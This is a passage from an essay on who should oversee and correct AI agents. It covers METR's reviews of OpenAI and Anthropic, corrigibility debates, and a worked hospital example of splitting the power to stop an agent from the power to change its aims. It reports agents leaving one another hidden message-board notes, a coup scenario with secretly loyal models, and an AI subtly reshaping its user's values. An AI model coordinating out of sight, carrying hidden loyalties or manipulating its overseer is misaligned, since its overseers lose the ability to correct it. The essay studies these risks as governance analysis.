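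The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced this behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The outside assessors therefore weren't asked to test OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. That claim is open to doubt because the notes that agents left one another in May also began with tasks they couldn't complete, and several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up such message boards since then. METR also cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute that describes similar behaviour by other companies' agents.

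The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the root cause of an agent's misbehaviour, and expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's researchers had six days, and OpenAI had already shut down the research model when they arrived, so their main contribution was to explain what had happened. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

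### Checking a developer's argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from its models, judging Anthropic's arguments instead of running new tests on the models. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found most of the evidence clearly presented but the reasoning poor in several places.

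The fullest example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

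The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also stated that it would help to rule a dangerous level of ability in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". This wording may have encouraged reassuring answers.

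Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But people who misunderstand a survey may err in either direction, and asking only these five to reconsider could lower the count of worried employees but not raise it. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after Anthropic got in touch, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

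METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A company can easily overlook this kind of gap in its evidence, because nobody has much reason to re-examine a conclusion that everyone accepts.

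Anthropic itself had told METR about the missing answer but hadn't treated it as an error. METR expected the company to correct its description of the survey, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. The correction would change only a claim about the model, but it matters because people rely on such claims when deciding whether to use or restrict a model.

Outside review is not routine, even at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. SecureBio is reviewing one part of that report.

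The first results from embedded assessors address a closely related question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For its October assessment, METR had far more evidence than a survey of 16 people. Better access had resolved its complaint that there was too little evidence, but the evidence was still hard to interpret. OpenAI's four assessors were only starting work in November.

### A fairer comparison

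In most of these cases, the designer knew about the flaw before the outsider reported it, or at least had the facts that revealed it. But the cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that outsiders add little. Companies decided which models and which weeks outsiders would study, and the attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim disclosed it. The cases also leave out most flaws that designers found and quietly repaired, and all flaws that both designers and outsiders missed.

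The designers also supplied most of the evidence. An outsider who works from a company's files will mostly report things that the company could have found there itself. In these cases, the designer and an outsider never separately examined the same agent for flaws that a third party already knew about, so we can't count how many each of them missed.

A fair test would need somebody to plant the flaws. Suppose a third party arranges for a company to train 20 versions of an agent and secretly alters the training data for ten of them. The company's team and a team of outsiders then examine all 20, with the same records, computing power and time. The company's team should be the people who ran the training, because having run it is one of the advantages the test is meant to measure. Neither team knows how many agents are flawed. The third party counts how many flaws each team finds and how many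 sound agents it wrongly calls flawed.

Suppose the company's team finds eight of the ten flaws and the outsiders find six. The company's team is then the better judge, but the outsiders' value depends on which six they found. They add nothing if the company had already found all six, but if their six include the two that the company missed, the teams together have found all ten.

The test could also include company staff who had no part in building the agents. If they did as well as the outsiders, not having built the agents would seem to matter more than being independent of the company. A second team of outsiders who could only query the agents would show how much of the first team's success depended on access.

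Value flaws are harder to test this way because the third party has no agreed answer to mark against, but it can still test whether people notice them. It could train an agent on a rule that many people reject, such as the hospital's rule about years of life, and have it examined by designers who believe in the rule and by outsiders who don't. The third party would record which teams mentioned that disabled patients always came last, without having to decide whether the ranking was unjust. It should then check what the designers changed after reading the outsiders' findings, since a reported flaw may still be there a year later.

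## Should the designer have the last word on correction?

In most present arrangements, only the designer can order a repair, so a flaw may stay in an agent even after it is reported. This makes the designer the sole arbiter, meaning that her verdict on whether and how to correct the agent is final. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee sends her a careful report on the ranking of disabled patients, and she reads it, disagrees and changes nothing. Should her disagreement be enough to leave the ranking as it is?

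Even the best judge available will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can overrule whoever has the last word. The choice of who should have it therefore depends on how well each candidate judges, what they could do with the power, and how far other people could limit the damage.

### Judging her own case

Lawyers have an old maxim that nobody should be judge in their own case (*nemo iudex in sua causa*). In 1610, the English judge Edward Coke applied it to a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine or imprison doctors who practised without a licence. He objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The college also seems to have received part of the fines. The hospital's designer has a similar conflict of interest. If she rules that the ranking is a flaw, she admits a fault in her own work and may have to pay for the repair.

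Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case "a misleading half-truth". American public law often breaks it. In many states, legislators draw the boundaries of the districts that elect them. Government agencies investigate and bring cases, then decide them under rules they wrote. A federal judge accused of bias decides whether to step aside, partly because another judge wouldn't know the background to the case. More generally, people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, so removing them can leave the decision to someone who knows very little.

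If Vermeule is right, critics who object that the designer is judging her own work must also show that another arbiter would do better overall, despite not knowing everything she knows.

However, the example of the federal judge better supports letting the designer rule first than letting her rule last. If a judge refuses to step aside, a higher court can review the refusal, though it usually defers to the judge. (Nobody reviews a Supreme Court justice's refusal.) The designer's knowledge is likewise a good reason to hear from her first and take her explanation seriously, but once she has given it, a reviewer knows much of what she knows. In the dispute over the ranking, both sides already agree about how the agent works, so her expertise does little to settle it.

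Review also takes time and money. Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, which often can't afford referees before the final rounds, so each player calls the balls that land on her own side. The hospital could similarly let the designer handle small repairs alone and bring in an independent overseer for serious disputes. But tennis players keep each other fairly honest because each can answer a bad call with one of her own, and a patient who thinks the designer has judged wrongly can't do that. Even among tennis players, Vermeule notes, selfish calls become more common as a match goes on.

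### A say for the people affected

Lawyers usually pair the maxim with another, that a judge should hear both sides. The designer's rule harms the disabled patient who loses a bed, not the designer. Patients and their families also notice things that are missing from the hospital's records. Even if they had nothing new to report, it would seem wrong to decide who gets treatment without asking anyone who might need it.

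The designer can reply that patients disagree and can't all direct the agent. Disabled patients may want an equal chance of a bed. The parents of a sick child may prefer the rule about years of life, because it tends to favour the young. A man who has waited since morning may want beds to go to whoever came first. An agent that took orders from all of them would change its aims several times a day. Patients also have an interest in the outcome, so they too would be judging their own cases. Vermeule warns that preventing one party from serving its own interests can make it easier for another to do so.

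This is a good argument against letting each patient change the agent, but it doesn't follow that the designer should decide for them. People who disagree about taxes still end up with one set of rates because they have a procedure for choosing it. In Holtman's example of the car factory, the public takes time to decide and then presses a single button. The hospital could leave the rule to an elected health authority or to a panel that includes several kinds of patient.

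Patients could also have a right to be heard without a right to decide. For this right to mean much, the hospital would have to tell them how the agent ranks them, and the designer would have to answer their objections with reasons. Someone else would then have to judge whether her answers were good enough, because otherwise she could listen to every objection and never change anything.

### What the maker could do with the power

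A designer who is honest but mistaken about disabled patients is a fairly mild danger. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a worse one, in which a few people control AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. They point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all that work and were loyal to him alone, he would not need anyone's cooperation.

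In one of their scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the staff want the system to refuse unethical instructions, but management argues that this would make it less productive, so the company builds it to follow any legal instruction. The head of the company could later tell the system to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the systems it designs, some of which might end up in the armed forces.

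An agent that accepts every correction from its designer will accept a corrupt one, even if nothing malfunctions. So as designers get better at making agents correctable, more depends on who corrects them.

Letting more people correct the agent adds more people who might misuse that power or let somebody steal it. Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone who can change an agent's aims has an independent 2% chance of misusing that power in a given year. If five people can each change the agent alone, the chance that at least one of them misuses the power is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, compared with 2% if only the designer can change it.

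If every change needs the agreement of two people, and their temptations are unrelated, the chance of misuse falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. It could rise most of the way back to 2% if one of them hired the other. Adding people makes misuse more likely if each can act alone and less likely if they must all agree. But requiring agreement also lets either person block a change that the agent needs.

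Forethought recommends sharing the most capable systems among several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. The groups can share the use of a system without all being allowed to alter it. Forethought also recommends that companies check models, training data and code for signs of secret loyalties, and build security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but thinks some would be harder to remove than others, especially if governments enforced them.

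### Who oversees the overseers?

Taking the last word from the designer means giving at least some of it to an overseer, who may be no more trustworthy. An independent commission draws Arizona's election districts. In 2011, the state's Republican governor and senate removed the commission's chair, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. American presidents need a good reason to dismiss members of certain agencies, such as the National Labor Relations Board. But Vermeule cites evidence that presidents typically control these agencies' policies by the end of their first term, partly by appointing people whose views they can predict.

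The hospital's manager could take over the ethics committee in the same way, by waiting for its members to retire. Giving them permanent seats would slow him down but might create a different bias. James Landis, who defended American regulators in the 1930s, complained that judges adapted slowly to the needs of the day and tended to apply the opinions of an earlier era. Committee members with permanent seats might likewise keep applying the medical ethics they learned when they were young.

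If overseers need watching, so do the people who watch them. In an 1816 case about whether the US Supreme Court could overturn state court decisions, Justice Joseph Story wrote that the right to decide "in the last resort, must rest somewhere". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a similar point about courts that strike down laws. Without an "endless chain of appeals", some person or institution makes the final decision and so rules on whether its own view is acceptable.

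If every arrangement has the defect of giving somebody the last word, that defect is no reason to prefer the designer or any other arbiter. We have to choose on other grounds, such as how often each arbiter is wrong and what happens when it is.

A hospital could stop adding overseers when the next one would do more harm than it prevented. Suppose the designer lets 60 bad decisions through each month. A committee would catch 40 of them, a second committee ten of the remaining 20, and a third only two of the last ten. If running each committee does as much harm as five bad decisions, by taking doctors away from their patients, the hospital should stop at two. Vermeule recommends weighing precautions in general this way, though he admits that people who design institutions mostly have to guess where to stop.

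Overseers can also watch one another in a circle. The committee could overrule the designer, a court could overrule the committee, and the legislature could change the law that the court applies. Voters, some of whom are patients, could replace the legislature. James Madison defended the separation of powers in the US Constitution on similar grounds, arguing that ambitious officials in each branch would hold back those in the others. Vermeule has doubts about this, because officials may care more about their party or careers than about their institution, and a contest between institutions needn't produce good decisions. Still, the designer would have to win over several bodies instead of one, which is harder if different people appoint them.

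An interested party may also keep its power but find it harder to use. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, which could let a majority remove its opponents. The drafters of the Constitution left this power with each house but required a two-thirds vote to guard against such abuse. Story later argued that giving the power to anyone else would threaten Congress's independence. During the drafting, a delegate named Morris objected that under a two-thirds rule a minority could protect a member who deserved to be expelled. The hospital would face the same trade-off if it required, say, four of the committee's five members to vote for a correction.

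### One principal

An agent needs a rule for whose corrections to accept, and the simplest is to obey one principal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms propose making this the agent's only fundamental goal. The agent would help its principal understand, guide and correct it, and would accept shutdown or new goals without resistance.

In the training examples Potham and Harms suggest for such an agent, it fails if its principal tells it to throw away all the food in a pantry and it gives the tins that are still good to a food bank. It also fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. In both cases, the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control over it. Potham and Harms want to avoid this because an agent with other goals may come to protect those goals, including from people who are trying to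 correct it.

An agent like this never has to decide which of two people to obey, or whether an order is wise. The drawback is that its behavior depends entirely on the principal. If the hospital's designer is the principal, the agent will go on ranking disabled patients last for as long as she wants it to. Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits and legal liability, as well as technical limits that would block some harmful actions whatever the principal ordered. But whoever sets those limits has a power that the principal lacks.

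Potham and Harms leave the question of agents with several principals to future research. But a single principal needn't be one person. The designer and the ethics committee could jointly be the principal if the agent followed only orders they had both agreed to.

### The billionaire's valet

A rule to obey one person doesn't settle which version of that person to obey. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A more helpful valet would bring a representative selection, or first ask what the billionaire wanted to base his decision on.

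Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could follow the wishes the man has now, the wishes he had in his prime, or the wishes he thinks he had.

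Armstrong doubts that forbidding methods such as lying and threats would keep an AI valet from taking control, because a valet that could convince anyone of anything in one pleasant conversation wouldn't need them. He concludes that we have to judge the valet by comparing what its employer ends up believing and valuing with what the employer ideally should. But a valet that knew what its employer ideally should value could act on that, so its willingness to accept correction would add little. At the end of *The limits of corrigibility*, he still recommends weaker forms of correctability as "training wheels" while people work out how to give an AI the right values.

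In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests judging the AI by what it is trying to do. If he asked an AI what it wanted from a conversation and it said it wanted to change his values, he would tell it to stop. An AI that wanted to carry on would have to lie, then lie again to support the first lie, and it would clearly no longer be accepting correction. Armstrong replies that true answers can mislead too. For example, the valet could say that it was helping its employer write his will as well as he could.

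Wei Dai, another commenter, describes a completely honest AI. It tells its user that he probably ought to value something he doesn't, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and it is good at explaining things. The user asks plenty of questions, gets honest answers and ends up convinced of something false.

Christiano hoped that a roughly correctable AI would become more correctable over time, because its user could keep correcting its remaining faults. Dai asks whether such an AI should answer to its user's original values or his current ones. If it answers to the original values, Dai sees nothing that would pull the AI back towards them after the user's values have changed. If it answers to the current values, the AI can change the standard by which its user corrects it.

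Christiano would give the current user the last word. He wants an AI that changes people's values only in ways they would want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He doesn't expect it to prevent every moral mistake. Dai worries that small errors about how people want their values to change could grow into large ones, and that many people have no clear wishes on the subject, so the AI's own habits would largely decide the result. Christiano agrees that these are real problems but considers them less urgent than making AI correctable at all. He thinks changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries have plausibly done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they didn't endorse.

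The hospital's designer faces a version of this problem. Every month, the agent sends her a report on how many years of life it has saved. The reports are accurate, but after two years she may find it hard to think about beds in any other way. If the agent answers to her current values, it has influenced the person meant to correct it, but if it answers only to what she wanted when she built it, she can't correct the ranking after meeting a disabled patient and changing her mind.

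Christiano's choice seems better, because an agent loyal to its designer's original values would preserve every flaw in them. But Dai's objection is a reason not to rely on one person whom the agent advises every day. An overseer who gets most of his information from wards and patients is less likely to drift in the same direction as the designer, and he can ask her why her views have changed.

### An outsider with one veto

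Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives an outsider a much narrower power. He imagines an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and then act on it. As a safeguard, someone outside the project, whom he calls the Last Judge, could look at the likely result and veto it once.

Because the Last Judge can't amend the plan, he has little opportunity to impose his own wishes. If he could send plans back as often as he liked, he could wait for one that suited him and would in effect be choosing the future. But a single yes or no is a crude form of correction. A Last Judge at the hospital could prevent the agent from starting work, but he couldn't approve it on condition that it gave disabled patients an equal chance. He would also have to find the flaw before the daughter or anyone else had seen the agent at work.

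### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's principals disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and that a model that chose its own overseer would be dangerous. It doesn't base its authority on any special wisdom. Claude can still disagree, and can refuse to help with something seriously unethical even if Anthropic asks.

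The constitution also says that if thieves take the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive or sabotage anyone, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. These limits protect people from a model that wrongly judges its developer to have turned bad, but a developer that really had turned bad could retrain the model until it helped. Claude's refusal may delay the misconduct, but people outside the company would have to stop it.

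OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's basic rules at the top. Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override these rules. OpenAI's reasons are mainly practical. It wants to give businesses and users a lot of freedom while preventing serious harm. The model should have no goals beyond the instructions that apply to it. In particular, it shouldn't try to evade shutdown or decide on its own to enforce laws or morals.

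OpenAI also commits to limits, for example that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance. But the company writes the rules and decides whether it has kept them. The *Model Spec* gives less detailed guidance than Anthropic's constitution on what a model should do if its developer acts illegitimately.

Both companies therefore keep the last word on correcting their models. Anthropic cites its legal responsibility, which is a fair reason for a model not to choose a different overseer by itself. It is a weaker reason for people to keep the current arrangement, because people can change the law.

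### Separating stopping from changing

A designer's power to correct an agent includes stopping it and changing its aims, but different people could hold these two powers. One arrangement would let any of several parties stop the agent but require the designer and an overseer to agree before anyone changed its aims.

Stopping an agent should be treated differently from changing its aims because a stop is usually easier to notice and undo. If somebody stops the hospital agent for no good reason, the staff will notice within hours and the hospital can start it again. If somebody changes the agent's aims to favour patients with a certain insurer, it may work as smoothly as before and nobody may notice for a year. Stopping also needs to be quick. Alexander Hamilton defended the US president's power to pardon rebels without consulting the legislature by arguing that "the loss of a week, a day,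 an hour, may sometimes be fatal". Similarly, a nurse who sees the agent turning away patients in error should be able to stop it without waiting for a committee.

A hospital that adopted this arrangement would also need rules for restarting the agent and for settling disagreements. It might divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent, wholly or for one kind of decision | The designer, the ethics committee, the senior nurse on duty or the patients' representative, each acting alone |
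| Keep it stopped for more than three days | Whoever stopped it, with the agreement of one of the others |
| Repair an execution flaw | The designer, who must record what she changed |
| Change the agent's aims | The designer and the ethics committee together |
| Settle a disagreement that lasts more than a month | The regional health authority |

While the agent is stopped, the hospital's bed managers allocate beds themselves. The agent has to check who is asking it to stop, because otherwise anyone could shut it down with a fake request.

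The misread ages are easy to fix. The nurse sees a 38-year-old patient listed on the screen as 83 and stops the agent. The designer corrects the date format, records the repair and restarts the agent that afternoon. The only difficulty is that a designer could pass off a change to the agent's aims as a repair, or change them by accident while retraining it. To guard against this, the committee could keep a few hundred invented cases, including many with disabled patients, and test the agent on them before and after every repair. If its choices changed in cases that had nothing to do with ages, the designer would need to explain why.

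The ranking is harder. The patients' representative stops the agent from deciding cases in which a disability shortens somebody's life, and the committee agrees to extend the stop. The committee then proposes giving disabled patients an equal chance of a bed, but the designer refuses. Neither can change the agent's aims without the other, so the outcome depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it went back to work under the old rule, the designer could keep that rule by doing nothing, but if it stayed off entirely, the committee could use the stoppage to force her to agree.

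Stopping only the disputed decisions gives neither side all it wants. The agent keeps allocating the other beds, which matters to the designer, while the bed managers decide the disputed cases without using the ranking. After a month, the health authority decides, so it has the last word on this question, and it could be wrong. But it can rule only on a dispute that the designer and the committee have failed to settle, after both have published their reasons, and it can't change the agent secretly.

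### A wrongful stop

If four parties can stop the agent, one of them will eventually do it by mistake. Suppose that during a winter flu outbreak, a disabled patient's daughter tells the patients' representative that her mother has lost a bed. The representative stops the whole agent. Three days later, the records show that the mother's disability doesn't shorten life and had no effect on the decision.

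The agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, so the bed managers have made about 100 in its place. Suppose five of these were wrong. The agent would have misread about two ages, so by the designer's count, the stop caused three extra mistakes. Critics of the ranking would also count about six decisions in which a disabled patient would have lost a bed because of the ranking. By their count, the agent would have made eight mistakes, three more than the bed managers, so even this unjustified stop did slightly more good than harm.

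If the bed managers were out of practice and got 15 decisions wrong, both sides would agree that the stop had done harm. The hospital can limit this harm by having its managers allocate beds regularly, perhaps one day a month. It could also ask whoever stops the agent to choose the narrowest stop that would fix the problem. The representative could have suspended only the decisions about disabled patients.

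If each of the four parties makes one wrongful stop every two years, the hospital will have two a year. By the designer's count, each causes three extra mistakes, so six patients a year would lose a bed. If the critics are right about the ranking, it wrongly denies 60 disabled patients a bed every month, so a stop that ended its use one month sooner would make up for ten years of wrongful stops. If the critics are wrong, the hospital still has to weigh the harm from wrongful stops against the benefit of catching any execution flaws sooner.

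Somebody could also stop the agent to gain an advantage. For example, a senior nurse might threaten to do it during a pay dispute. The three-day limit helps, because he would need one of the others to support a longer stop. But he could stop the agent again on the fourth day. The hospital would therefore also need a rule against repeated stops without new evidence, and a way to take the power from anyone who abused it.

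This arrangement suits the hospital because people can take over the agent's work. It would be dangerous if the agent were landing an aircraft or defending a power grid from an attack. If military systems worked this way, people planning a coup might only need to stop the ones that could resist them. Stopping agents like these should probably mean switching to a simple backup system, and more than one person should have to approve it.

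Unlike most outside overseers of AI companies, the hospital also controls the computers its agent runs on. If the designer changes the agent's aims without the committee's consent, the hospital can refuse to install the new version. An AI company trains and runs its models on machines it controls, so it could promise an overseer a joint say over the models' aims and then change them without the overseer's consent. To prevent this, the overseer would need some control over the machines, such as a second key required to start any training run, or the support of a regulator that could punish the company for breaking its promise.
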